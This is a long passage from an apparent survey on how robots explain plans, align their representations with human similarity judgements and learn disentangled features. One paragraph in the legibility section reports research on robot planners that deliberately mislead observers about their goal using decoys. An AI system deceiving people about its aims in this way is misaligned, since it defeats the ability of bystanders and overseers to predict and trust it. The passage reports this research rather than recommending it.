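The first experiment put 22 people in the robot's position. Each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that the plan worked and was the best possible, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as they could, and they mostly gave the shortest sufficient correction. People can evidently explain plans the way the theory describes, but here they were brief only when asked. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary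 than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the plan with particular routes the commander might have expected, much like the contrastive explanations Miller describes.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. They won 50 points for judging correctly whether the robot's plan was the best possible or only workable, lost 20 for a wrong judgement, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. When the explanation showed only that the plan worked, they generally didn't conclude that it was the best, so they weren't just trusting the robot. The study had no comparison group without explanations, the participants were mostly young men, and the commander's model was wrong only about the map.

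Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map, which suggests that surprising plans aren't the only ones that need explaining. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a plan. People can share a robot's model and still be unable to work out what follows from it, and correcting their model won't help them do so.

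The same experiment shows that a robot's plans can be much less efficient when it behaves as people expect. On average, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that needed no explanation had a cost of 16, almost three times as much. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared a single explanation with a conversation. Its 97 participants read about Roomie, an imaginary home robot that had lost its internet connection, and asked why. Forty-nine got one explanation, computed by model reconciliation on the assumption that they knew what the introduction had told them. The other 48 could choose follow-up questions from a list of four. On four multiple-choice questions about the fault, the first group averaged 0.30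 correct answers and the second 2.60. Satisfaction was 2.94 out of 5 in the first group and 3.57 in the second.

The gap in understanding is very large, but it partly reflects how much each group could find out. Random guessing would earn 0.4 even with ten options per question, so the single explanation probably left out most of what the questions covered. In the conversation group, the 11 people who asked only one question averaged 1.18 and the 37 who asked more averaged 3.02, though those who asked more may also have been more attentive. People don't seem to learn much about the robot from an explanation just long enough to make one plan look right.

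### Sakai and Nagai's four requirements

Sakai and Nagai use model reconciliation to define what a robot needs in order to explain itself:

1. The robot has a decision space that people can interpret, meaning a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another.
2. The robot estimates the user's own decision space and way of planning.
3. The robot works out which information the user needs in order to understand its policy.
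4. The robot puts this information into words or pictures that the user can take in.

The second requirement covers what the user doesn't know. Most adults know that opening a front door takes a key, but a toddler whose parents always open it may not, so an explanation for the toddler should include the key and which way to turn it. The third requirement is based on findings that people prefer explanations with few causes. The fourth allows for users who understand the same words differently.

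The other requirements depend on the first, because a robot can't correct someone's idea of its states and actions unless it has states and actions the person recognises. Sakai and Nagai define a decision space as interpretable to a user if the user's own way of planning, applied to that space, produces a plan. They take this to imply that the states and actions are natural to people and that the transitions between them obey ordinary rules such as the laws of physics. But the definition doesn't seem to imply naturalness, so that has to be a separate condition. A patient person could find a route through a chart of 50 numbered states without knowing what any number stood for.

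A classical planner meets this condition because an engineer wrote its states and actions in human terms. A learned policy turns camera images into arm movements, and nothing it computes in between has to correspond to a state like "the refrigerator is empty" or an action like "open the pantry".

Sakai and Nagai's preferred solution is a world model, a network that learns from the robot's own experience how its actions change what it senses. They think this could produce an interpretable decision space without direct human intervention, as long as the system can convert the robot's observations into a form that people understand. Most of the difficulty is in that conversion. A world model that predicts camera images partly meets the condition, since a user can look at a predicted picture of an empty refrigerator, but one that predicts only positions in a latent space gives the user no picture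 to look at.

Actions are also a problem, because users want to know why the robot went to the pantry, not why its gripper turned by four degrees. Sakai and Nagai recognise that a world model learned from motor commands would need to group those commands into larger actions, and suggest that a robot could give each action a meaning by comparing the situations before and after it.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a way to add an interpretable decision space to a system that already works. The user names concepts, and engineers train a classifier to recognise each one from examples. If the user asks why the robot didn't go to the refrigerator, a program simulates the user's plan and finds the step that fails, in this case taking out the drink. It then samples other situations in which that step succeeds and looks for a concept that is present in all of them but absent in the failed attempt.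 If that concept is "there is a fizzy drink in the refrigerator", the program has found a correction to the user's model. It can also calculate a confidence level for the correction, which matters because the classifiers make mistakes, and it can request new concepts if the existing ones aren't enough.

Like Hayes and Shah's descriptions of robot controllers, this method can't show what the network itself reacted to, which may have been the brother's glass by the sink. A planner doesn't have this problem, because the robot explains its plan with the same model that produced it.

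### Legible behaviour from an unfamiliar model

The formula for legibility includes a path, some goals and the observer's idea of an efficient route, but nothing about what happens inside the robot. A network could score well by copying clear, slightly exaggerated reaching movements from its teacher, even if its latent space groups cups by the shadows they cast. One could therefore object that legible behaviour only makes people feel they understand the robot.

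A bystander may not need a robot to represent the world in human concepts. Someone who walks past a moving arm needs to know where it will be in the next few seconds, and can work that out from its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa cite psychology research showing that people interpret others' actions as directed at goals, and that they extend this to robots. People also avoid colliding with strangers on the pavement without knowing how those strangers represent the pavement. Requiring every robot that a pedestrian might meet to use human concepts internally would need further justification.

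The reply works only if the robot goes where it seems to be going. A motion planner can choose a path that reveals its goal, but a learned policy may have no goal. Suppose a network has learned to reach for the place where a cup stood during training. While the cup stays there, bystanders will predict the arm's movement correctly. If someone moves the cup and puts a glass of water near its old place, bystanders may confidently predict that the arm will avoid the glass, and be wrong. OpenVLA and π0 failed when testers moved objects slightly, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

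A robot can also deliberately mislead people about its goal, using the same model of the observer that helps it reveal the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues describe planners that keep several goals plausible, and others that make a decoy look more likely than the real goal. A bystander who sees only the robot's movement can't tell that its apparent goal is a decoy until the robot changes course.

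Teachers and engineers need more from an explanation than bystanders do. An engineer deciding whether the arm can work in a new kitchen wants to know what it will do there, and can't infer much about that from how legible its movements were in the old one. It would help to know whether the robot's internal concepts match people's, a property researchers call representation alignment.

Familiarity can make up for some of this. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will have less need for explicable behaviour as they get used to a robot, but will still need legible and predictable behaviour to coordinate with it. After a few months, a family may know that its robot always takes the long way round the table, and stop wondering why. But they have learned only how it behaves in situations they have watched, so if someone moves the table, they may be as surprised as anyone else by what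 the robot does.

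## Should a robot group things as people do?

Hristov and colleagues want a robot to judge similarity as people do when it groups items. Researchers can read a robot's latent space directly, but they have to infer a person's representation from behaviour, usually by asking which things are alike. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on measuring how closely two such representations agree and on increasing that agreement.

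### Agreement on triplets

A common measure of agreement takes three items at a time. A person and a robot agree on items A, B and C if both find A closer to B than to C, or both find A closer to C. The person is asked which is closer, while the robot's answer is computed from distances in its latent space, where A is closer to B if d(f(A), f(B)) < d(f(A), f(C)). Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, define a robot's alignment with a person by how nearly the two give the same answers over all possible triplets. In practice, researchers use a sample. The measure uses only the order of the distances, so people don't need a unit for similarity.

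Suppose the robot describes each object with one number for colour and one for shape, placing a red ball at (1, 1), a red cube at (1, −1) and a blue ball at (−1, 1). The red ball is then 2 units from each of the others. If we double every colour value, the blue ball is 4 units from the red ball while the red cube is still 2 units away, so the robot groups by colour. If we double the shape values instead, it groups by shape. Stretching a layout can therefore change its groupings, but rotating it does not, because rotation keeps all the distances the same.

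| Question | Colour stretched | Shape stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Is the red ball closer to the red cube or the blue ball? | Red cube | Blue ball |
| Is the red cube closer to the red ball or the blue ball? | Red ball | Red ball |
| Is the blue ball closer to the red ball or the red cube? | Red ball | Red ball |

A person who sorts by shape would agree with the colour-sorting robot on two of the three questions, but they would fill their trays differently. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a robot and a person group things the same way, unless the sample includes enough triplets in which colour and shape conflict.

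### Similar in what respect?

The properties of the three objects don't determine whether the red ball is more like the cube or the blue ball. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) argued that this is true of similarity in general, because any two things share as many properties as we care to list. For example, both balls and the cube are lighter than a piano. Goodman compared similarity to motion, which makes sense only relative to something, and wrote that "is similar to" functions as "little more than a blank to be filled". Once we say how two things are similar, the notion of similarity seems unnecessary, because "similar in colour" just means "having nearly the same colour".

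If Goodman is right, a robot can't meet the requirement as Hristov and colleagues worded it, because there is no single human notion of similarity for it to match.

Experiments also suggest that people's judgements of similarity don't behave like distances. In Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977), 66 of 69 Israeli students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". Other students rated 21 pairs of countries, and their ratings were higher on average when they were asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one. A distance is the same in both directions, so distances in a latent space can't reproduce this asymmetry.

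The same problem can arise with triplets. Suppose a person finds A closer to B than to C, B closer to C than to A, and C closer to A than to B. If these answers reflected distances, AB would be shorter than AC, BC shorter than AB, and AC shorter than BC, which is impossible. No amount of training can make a robot that compares plain distances fully agree with such a person. Tversky still thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts.

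Tversky's best-known result is that people's judgments of similarity depend on the choices they are given. He asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky argued that Norway made people think about geography instead of politics.

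This result is weaker than it looks, because Norway may have taken votes from Sweden. Norway got 26%, so the two countries together got 40%, not far below Sweden's 49% in the other group. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with larger samples and also asked people to rank all the options, which removes the effect of split votes. Choices shifted as Tversky had found, but by less. In the rankings, the combined effect across the four studies was close to zero and not statistically significant, although one study found a clear shift.

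Context also affects which things people judge to be similar. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the experimenter mentioned pets. It also cites research in which young children matched objects by shape more often when the experimenter called an object a "wug" and asked for another wug than when the experimenter asked them to "find another one". A robot told to fetch "another ball" gets a comparable hint about what counts as similar.

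Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that comparing two things helps to determine the respects in which people compare them. In one of their experiments, students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. One drawing could have three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump at the side counted as a prong. Students tended to give it the same number of prongs as the three- or four-pronged shape shown beside it. Across 17 sets of ambiguous drawings, descriptions that fitted the neighbouring drawing were about three times as common as those that fitted the alternative that was not shown.

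They also answer the objection that similarity adds nothing once someone specifies the respect in which two things are alike. Judgements of similarity are useful because they usually combine many properties. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake has reason to be careful, even without knowing which of the shared properties goes with venom. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) likewise concludes that Goodman's criticisms contain insights but don't justify abandoning the concept.

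This reply keeps similarity useful to psychologists, who can study how the respects in which things are compared vary, but an engineer still has to choose them. The requirement therefore needs to specify a task, because colour matters for filling trays by colour but not for stacking. It also needs to specify a person, because people group things differently. Medin and colleagues describe research in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts by the underlying principle, so a robot that matched one group would not match the other. Finally, it needs to specify a context, including what else is on the table and what the person has just said. Engineers could then test whether, on triplets drawn from a given task, the robot orders the distances as a given person does in a given context.

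### Asking people which movements are alike

Two robot-learning projects from 2023 put triplets into practice. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, start from a robot that carries coffee. One day its owner wants it to keep a favourite mug close to the table in case it slips, and another day to stay well above a steaming meal. The owner's preference changes, but height above the table matters both times. They therefore teach the robot what matters separately from what the owner prefers:

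1. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike.
2. Training brings those two closer together in the latent space and pushes the third away. The penalty is max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0), where A and P are the chosen pair, N is the odd one out, d is the squared distance and α is a safety margin. The penalty disappears once N is further from A than P is by at least α. The program adds a second penalty with A and P swapped.
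3. The robot then learns an individual's preferences, using this representation, from questions about which of two movements the person prefers.

In simulation, a program answered the similarity questions in place of a person, using four features such as distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a network that learned to compress and reconstruct movements, networks trained directly on preferences, and an untrained network with random weights. After 1,000 questions, in both a small grid world and a simulated arm, their method's representation allowed a linear formula to recover the four features most accurately and the robot to predict new preferences most accurately. With only 100 questions about the arm, their method predicted preferences no better than the untrained network.

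The untrained network often did better than those trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks had learned features that just happened to correlate with the preferences in training. If so, a robot that learns the wrong grouping can do worse than one that groups things at random.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm. The representation learned from their answers was about twice as good as the untrained network's at predicting height above the table and distance from the laptop. It also predicted preferences better, even for people who hadn't answered similarity questions. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the untrained network was the only comparison.

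The researchers had also filled in Goodman's blank by telling participants that height and distance from the laptop were the features of interest. They acknowledge having almost "engineered" their participants' representations. Even so, some participants struggled when one pair of movements matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. This is the same problem as in the red ball example. Tversky noted that people who judge the overall similarity of figures differing in colour and shape sometimes rely on only one of the two.

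Tian and colleagues worked with camera images, starting with a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusting its last layer using 150 ranked triplets of robot videos. Training placed the best video in each triplet closer to the second best than to the worst. A simulated arm then practised a task, earning more reward the more closely its own video resembled a good demonstration. The program compared videos using optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible.

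In the main task, the user wanted the arm to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. The arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as when it practised with the user's true reward. With other image networks, or with a network that learned to predict the reward directly from the same rankings, it rarely succeeded more than 10% of the time. With just 25 triplets, it succeeded 45% of the time. In a harder version, where the user cared about the objects' shape, not their colour, it succeeded about 65% of the time. Rewards learned from videos of one make of arm also worked for another make.

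The "user" in all these experiments was a program that ranked videos by a known formula. The arm's policy also received the exact positions of the objects and used images only to compute its reward. The results show that triplets can convey a simple, consistent preference efficiently, but the experiments didn't test the method with real people, who may hesitate or contradict themselves.

The two projects also mean different things by "similar". For Tian and colleagues, two videos are similar if the user likes them about equally. This specifies in what respect the videos are similar, as Goodman demanded, but it ties the representation to one task. A robot that has learned to ignore colour while pushing blocks may have to learn about colour again before it can sort balls. Bobu and colleagues try to avoid this by asking about similarity without mentioning a preference, which makes their questions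 harder to answer.

### Recent measurements

Much of the recent research on "human-robot alignment" aims instead to let robots learn from videos of people. *HARP-VLA* (2026) trains a network to place a video of a person doing a task near a video of a robot doing the same task. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) does something similar for single frames, and its test comes closer to the requirement. The researchers marked the stages of each task by hand, then checked whether the robot frame nearest to a given human frame came from the same stage. Their method made more correct matches than the alternatives, both on familiar kinds of recordings and on four tasks filmed separately. The test measures agreement with a human grouping in a respect fixed beforehand, although the researchers supplied that grouping themselves.

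Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, asked whether a familiar grouping might arise without being taught. They trained a simulated agent to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by copying the actions of a program that could already follow them. The agent's representation of the instructions came to resemble those of large language models, scoring 0.70 to 0.73 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, nearly as high as language models score when compared with each other. But the simulated world was tiny, the instructions differed only in action, object and colour, and the study compared the agent with other networks, not with people.

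Larger studies have compared people with models that don't control robots. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects, made by people, a language model and a model that also handles images. Representations derived from the models' judgements strongly resembled the one derived from people's.

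*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows that people group things differently depending on context, which such comparisons can miss. In one example, a network with fixed distances is given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. People who see the three alongside a picture of a deer pick the canoe. Born and colleagues trained a small additional network that uses the context picture to stretch or shrink directions in the latent space before measuring similarity, much as we stretched colour and shape above. This predicted people's choices up to 15% better than a model that ignored context, and it helped even with networks that other researchers had already tuned to match human judgements.

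The study tested networks including DINOv2 and SigLIP, which OpenVLA uses to process camera images. A fixed latent space evidently loses some of what people mean by "alike", but the study didn't measure how much this affects a robot's actions.

### Groupings that people lack

A robot might do its job better with groupings that few people would choose. A gripper needs about the same force for a rubber duck and a rubber ball, and more for a polished orb, so it helps the robot to group the duck with the ball. Few people sorting objects on a table would do this, but they can understand the role of friction once someone mentions it. A robot might also group objects by a feature of their outline that suits a two-fingered gripper but has no name in any language.

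Some evidence suggests that models can do well even when they group things differently from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that better-performing image-recognition models often match human similarity judgements less well. They also describe a study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths of how well models learn a new task from a few examples. Models that strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with people needed much less data than those that agreed moderately. This suggests that moving closer to human groupings doesn't always make a robot a better learner. However, the study wasn't about robots, so it doesn't show that strong disagreement is harmless in a robot working in a kitchen.

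The main argument for grouping things as people do is that people give examples and expect the robot to extend them as they would. If a teacher puts the rubber ball in a tray and the robot adds the duck because it is also rubber, the robot has misunderstood the teacher, even though it is right about the material. Another argument comes from Medin and colleagues, who think that human perception has evolved so that things that look alike tend to be alike in ways that matter to people. That is a good reason for a robot to start from human groupings, though a weaker one where the robot's body differs from ours.

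A robot can use friction to set its grip and colour to pick the tray, as long as its representation keeps both. Hristov and colleagues allow their model more dimensions than the teacher has concepts, so that it can record things like an object's position. Their requirement that a robot group things as people do is easier to defend if it covers only the groupings the robot uses to extend a person's examples or instructions to new cases.

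We still need a way to tell a useful unfamiliar grouping from a spurious one. Performance in training can't settle this, as Goodman's example of "grue" illustrates. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. Quine (1969) connects this to similarity, arguing that green things form a kind, a group that supports predictions about new cases. A spurious grouping, like grue, fits all the old cases but fails on new ones.

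The test is therefore whether a grouping still predicts something the task depends on after someone breaks its accidental links. Suppose a network places the rubber duck near the rubber ball, and both stood by a window throughout training. It may have grouped them by friction or by light. Engineers can find out by separating the two:

| New object | Place | Near the ball if the network tracks friction? | Near the ball if it tracks light? |
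|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber block | In shade | Yes | No |
| Polished block | By the window | No | Yes |

The engineers then measure how much force each block needs to stop slipping. If the network places the rubber block near the ball, and the two need about the same force, the grouping is worth keeping, even if nobody would have thought of it. If it places the polished block there, the robot will probably grip that block too gently and drop it. The engineers can run this test without a name for the grouping, but they have to guess which accidental links to break, which is harder without a name.

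A grouping that passes the test for one task may not be safe for another. A carving knife and a wooden spoon may have handles of the same width and roughness, so a robot can rightly group them together when it picks them up. But when it hands one to a child, it should put them in different groups, as people do.

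## Should the dimensions of a robot's representation be ones people understand?

A robot can correctly put a carving knife and a spoon in different groups even if nobody knows what the numbers in its representation stand for. Hristov and colleagues also want a human expert to be able to understand the factors of variation in the robot's model.

We can picture each number in the representation as a dial. When someone turns one dial and leaves the others alone, the expert should be able to say what changes in the scene. This requires each dial to control a single factor of variation that the expert recognises. A dial that makes a ball both redder and bigger fails because it mixes two factors. A dial that changes only the polarisation of reflected light controls a single factor, but few people would recognise it.

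A robot can group things as people do even if people can't interpret its individual dimensions. Rotating the sorting arm's latent space by 45 degrees kept every distance the same but turned each dimension into a mixture of colour and type. Understandable dimensions can also produce the wrong groupings, as in a network that places a pale yellow ball next to a pale blue one. Suppose the network's dimensions are hue, from −1 for blue to 1 for yellow, and brightness, from −5 for dark to 5 for pale. The pale yellow ball at (1, 5) is then 2 units from the pale blue one at (−1, 5) and 10 units from a dark yellow one at (1, −5).

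An engineer can repair that network by dividing the brightness values by ten. If each dial mixed hue and brightness, the engineer would first have to work out which combination of dials represented brightness.

### Letting a network find the factors

Much of the research on readable dimensions is about whether a network can find them without anyone naming them. It builds on the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder reduces a picture to a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The only goal of training is for the rebuilt picture to match the original, so the encoder can mix colour, size and position in any way that the decoder can undo.

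A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and puts a price on information. As Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe it, training works as follows:

1. For each dimension, the encoder outputs a centre μ and a spread σ instead of a single number.
2. The program picks a random value around that centre, z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1.
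3. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the random values.
4. Training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty, which grows as each dimension's bell curve departs from the standard one.

The penalty for one dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder always outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives pure noise. If it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the decoder receives a fairly precise value, and the penalty is about 3.8.

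Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied this penalty by a weight β, usually greater than 1. With β = 4, the penalty for the same precise value is about 15, so the value is worth sending only if it makes the rebuilt picture much better. Burgess and colleagues illustrated the effect with pictures of white shapes on a black background. They gave a simplified model the true factors and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on. The model passed on position first, then added size, then shape, and finally rotation. Position came first because drawing a shape even a few pixels out of place makes the rebuilt picture a poor match for the original.

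This also suggests why each factor might get its own dimension. The decoder needs position more precisely than size, and the encoder sets the noise for each dimension separately. If two dimensions each mixed position with size, both would have to be precise, and the network would be penalized for encoding size more precisely than it needed to.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the alignment to the same source, a simplification that keeps the noise in each dimension independent of the noise in the others. They point out that the VAE's design doesn't explicitly require the alignment. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) gives a small example in which 96 orientations form a ring in latent space. When the noise was equal in all directions, the ring showed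 no tendency to align with the axes. When the noise could differ between dimensions, the ring became a rounded square, with 75% of its segments within 22.5 degrees of an axis, compared with 50% for a circle.

The β-VAE did very well on its makers' own test. A program produced pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. A simple classifier then tried to identify the shared factor from the differences between the pictures' latent numbers. It was right 99% of the time with a β-VAE, 62% with a plain VAE and 46% with raw pixels. On photographs of celebrities, the β-VAE found one dimension for skin colour and another for how vivid the picture was. It also found one that turned elderly men into younger women, combining age and gender, which most people would call separate factors.

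With the extra weight, rebuilt pictures are often blurry, and the network may drop factors that change only a few pixels. For a robot that handles glasses, a hairline crack may matter more than the glass's exact position, but such a network would drop the crack first. Hristov and colleagues make the same general point, that the factors that best explain how pictures vary may not be the ones that matter for a task. If β is too high, the network can encode too few factors and mixes them again.

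### What counts as disentangled

Researchers agree that a disentangled representation separates the factors of variation, but not on what a factor is or how many dimensions it may have. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from the ways the world can change. In their example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up or down, or change colour in steps around a colour wheel. Each kind of change leaves the object's other properties the same. They call a representation disentangled if it divides into parts so that each kind of change affects only its own part.

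Under this definition, a part may have several dimensions, and its axes may point in any direction. The colour part could be one number for hue or three numbers for red, green and blue. Whether a representation is entangled also depends on which kinds of change someone has chosen to separate. A part that mixes sideways and vertical position is entangled if we count these as two kinds of change, but not if we count all movement as one.

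Some changes can't be separated. If you turn a mug by 90 degrees around one axis and then around another, it ends up facing a different way than if you do the turns in the opposite order. No representation can therefore meet the definition of disentanglement by giving rotation around each of the three axes its own part. Yet pilots and robot engineers routinely talk about roll, pitch and yaw, so a set of dimensions can make sense to trained people without being disentangled in this sense.

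Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, set out to measure disentanglement rather than define it once and for all. Their method needs data whose true factors someone already knows. A program learns to predict each factor from the representation, and records how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. This gives three scores:

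- Disentanglement is high if each dimension helps to predict only one factor.
- Completeness is high if each factor can be predicted from only one dimension.
- Informativeness is high if the dimensions together predict the factors accurately.

Suppose there are K factors, and p_j is the share of a dimension's importance that goes to predicting factor j. The dimension's disentanglement score is 1 + Σ p_j log_K p_j. With two factors, a dimension scores 1 if it helps predict only colour, and 0 if it helps predict colour and type equally. A split of 90% to 10% scores only 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to how the importance for predicting one factor is divided among the dimensions.

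| How the representation describes colour and type | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension for each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two dimensions, each an equal mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two dimensions for colour, one for type | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |

The equal mixture is the rotated layout of the sorting arm. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) use such a case to show that a simple linear formula can recover every factor perfectly from a representation with the worst possible disentanglement score. The representation with two colour dimensions gets a lower completeness score, although Higgins and colleagues' definition accepts it. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that a circular factor, such as hue on a colour wheel, doesn't fit neatly into one dimension.

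The β-VAE did less well on these measures. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on pictures of a teapot in different colours and from different angles. With a linear predictor, the β-VAE scored 0.66 for disentanglement, the plain VAE 0.67, and InfoGAN, a rival method, 0.75. Researchers still use the measures. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies an extended version to methods for finding known concepts inside networks. Sparse autoencoders are now a common tool in that field.

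### Why pictures alone are not enough

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find the true factors from pictures alone without making assumptions about them. An example with two factors that each follow a bell curve shows why.

Suppose a program draws pictures of balls. It picks a colour c, where higher means redder, and a size s, independently and each from the standard bell curve. Now define two new factors:

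u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2

Raising u makes the ball redder and bigger, while raising v makes it bigger and less red. Like c and s, u and v are independent and follow standard bell curves. A second program could therefore pick u and v at random, work out c = (u − v)/√2 and s = (u + v)/√2, and draw the ball. Both programs produce the same pictures equally often, so a network given only the pictures can't determine whether the underlying factors are colour and size or u and v.

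The change from c and s to u and v is a 45-degree rotation. It works because rotating the combined distribution of two equal, independent bell curves leaves it unchanged. Not every distribution has this symmetry. If colour and size were both equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their possible combinations would form a square, and rotating it would give a diamond. The theorem covers these cases too. Any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the pictures the same.

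The β-VAE's successes are consistent with the theorem because the β-VAE has built-in assumptions. It favours dimensions that need different amounts of precision, so it can separate position from size if position affects the pixels more. If two factors affect the pixels about equally, as horizontal and vertical position often do, this preference does little to favour one pair of axes over another.

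Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such assumptions work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of pictures, using the β-VAE and five related methods. They gave each method six penalty strengths and trained every combination from 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

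An engineer could train many networks and keep the best, but scoring them requires knowing the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) tested picking a setting that had scored well in other runs. When the pictures and the measure stayed the same, this did at least as well as a random choice in 81% of trials. That fell to 59% with different pictures, and to 55%, little better than chance, when the measure changed too. The paper also reports that the measures don't always agree on what is disentangled, so the choice of measure matters.

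They also found no reliable sign that disentangled representations let a later program learn from fewer examples. This weakens one common argument for disentanglement, though most of the networks' representations weren't very disentangled. The pictures were simple, and the study didn't test whether people could understand the dimensions.

For a robot to learn the factors people use, something besides the pictures has to pick them out. People can do this by labelling examples, as the teacher in the Edinburgh sorting task did, or engineers can build in assumptions about the world. A robot can also learn by acting. When it pushes a ball, the ball's position changes but its colour doesn't. Higgins and colleagues suggest that this kind of exploration could reveal useful ways to divide up changes, and *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019)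 argues that learning representations that fit their definition requires interacting with the environment.

A robot that learns by acting won't always find factors that people understand, though. If its wrist always twists as the arm lifts, every object it picks up will turn as it rises. The robot could then treat height and angle as a single factor, which would suit its own body but confuse a person watching.

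### Independent dimensions and understandable ones

Methods like the β-VAE look for dimensions that vary independently. In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues noted that independence isn't enough, because older statistical methods can find independent dimensions that don't match the factors behind the data. Independence isn't necessary either. Bigger objects tend to be heavier, but people can still distinguish size from weight. A network trained to have independent dimensions might replace weight with something like "heavier than you'd expect for its size".

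Even when two factors are independent, people may not perceive them separately. The psychologist Wendell Garner called dimensions separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other, as with colour and shape, and integral if people tend to perceive them together, as with the hue and brightness of a patch of paint. In a typical experiment, people sort cards as fast as they can. Random changes in shape hardly slow them down when they sort by colour, but random changes in brightness do slow them down when they sort by hue.

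A network could have one dimension for hue and another for brightness, and untrained users might still have trouble telling what each one did. A painter would probably find it easier, so a requirement that dimensions be understandable has to specify whose understanding counts. The factors used to generate the data can also be far from the ones people are familiar with. The program that drew Eastwood and Williams's teapots set the amounts of red, green and blue separately, so a perfect score on their test required a dimension for green. Adding green light to a bright red teapot turns it yellow, which few people would expect from a dimension called "green".

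Separable dimensions also complicate the claim that a robot's groupings don't depend on its axes. When people judge similarity along integral dimensions, their answers roughly follow straight-line distance, which stays the same when the axes rotate. Along separable dimensions, their answers are closer to city-block distance, which is the sum of the differences in each dimension and changes with the axes. In the sorting arm's original layout, the red juggling ball is 2 units from the red orb and 4 from the blue orb by city-block distance. In the rotated layout, it is 2.8 units from both. A robot that compared objects by city-block distance would need the right axes to group them as people do.

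### Asking people to use the dials

Disentanglement scores measure how closely a network's dimensions match a list of true factors, not whether people understand them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested people's understanding directly. Each participant saw a target picture and a second picture they could change with unlabelled dials, one for each dimension. They had to turn the dials until the pictures matched closely enough. The researchers reasoned that people would do this faster and more reliably if they understood what each dial did.

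For pictures of simple shapes, the true factors were shape, size, rotation and two for position. The researchers also used pictures of curves, made by adding a straight line to a wave. For each kind of picture, 15 people recruited online tried three sets of five dials. They could skip a puzzle if they hadn't solved it after about 30 seconds.

| Source of the dials | Shape puzzles solved | Curve puzzles solved |
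|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The order matches the disentanglement scores, which is good evidence that those scores measure something people can use. But people with the true factors still failed on a quarter of the shape puzzles, so separate factors alone don't make a representation easy to use.

During a pilot, one of three people who thought aloud found it confusing that two of the VAE's dials moved the shape diagonally. These dials resembled u and v in the example of the balls. The person could see exactly what each dial did to the picture, but had to experiment to move the shape straight up.

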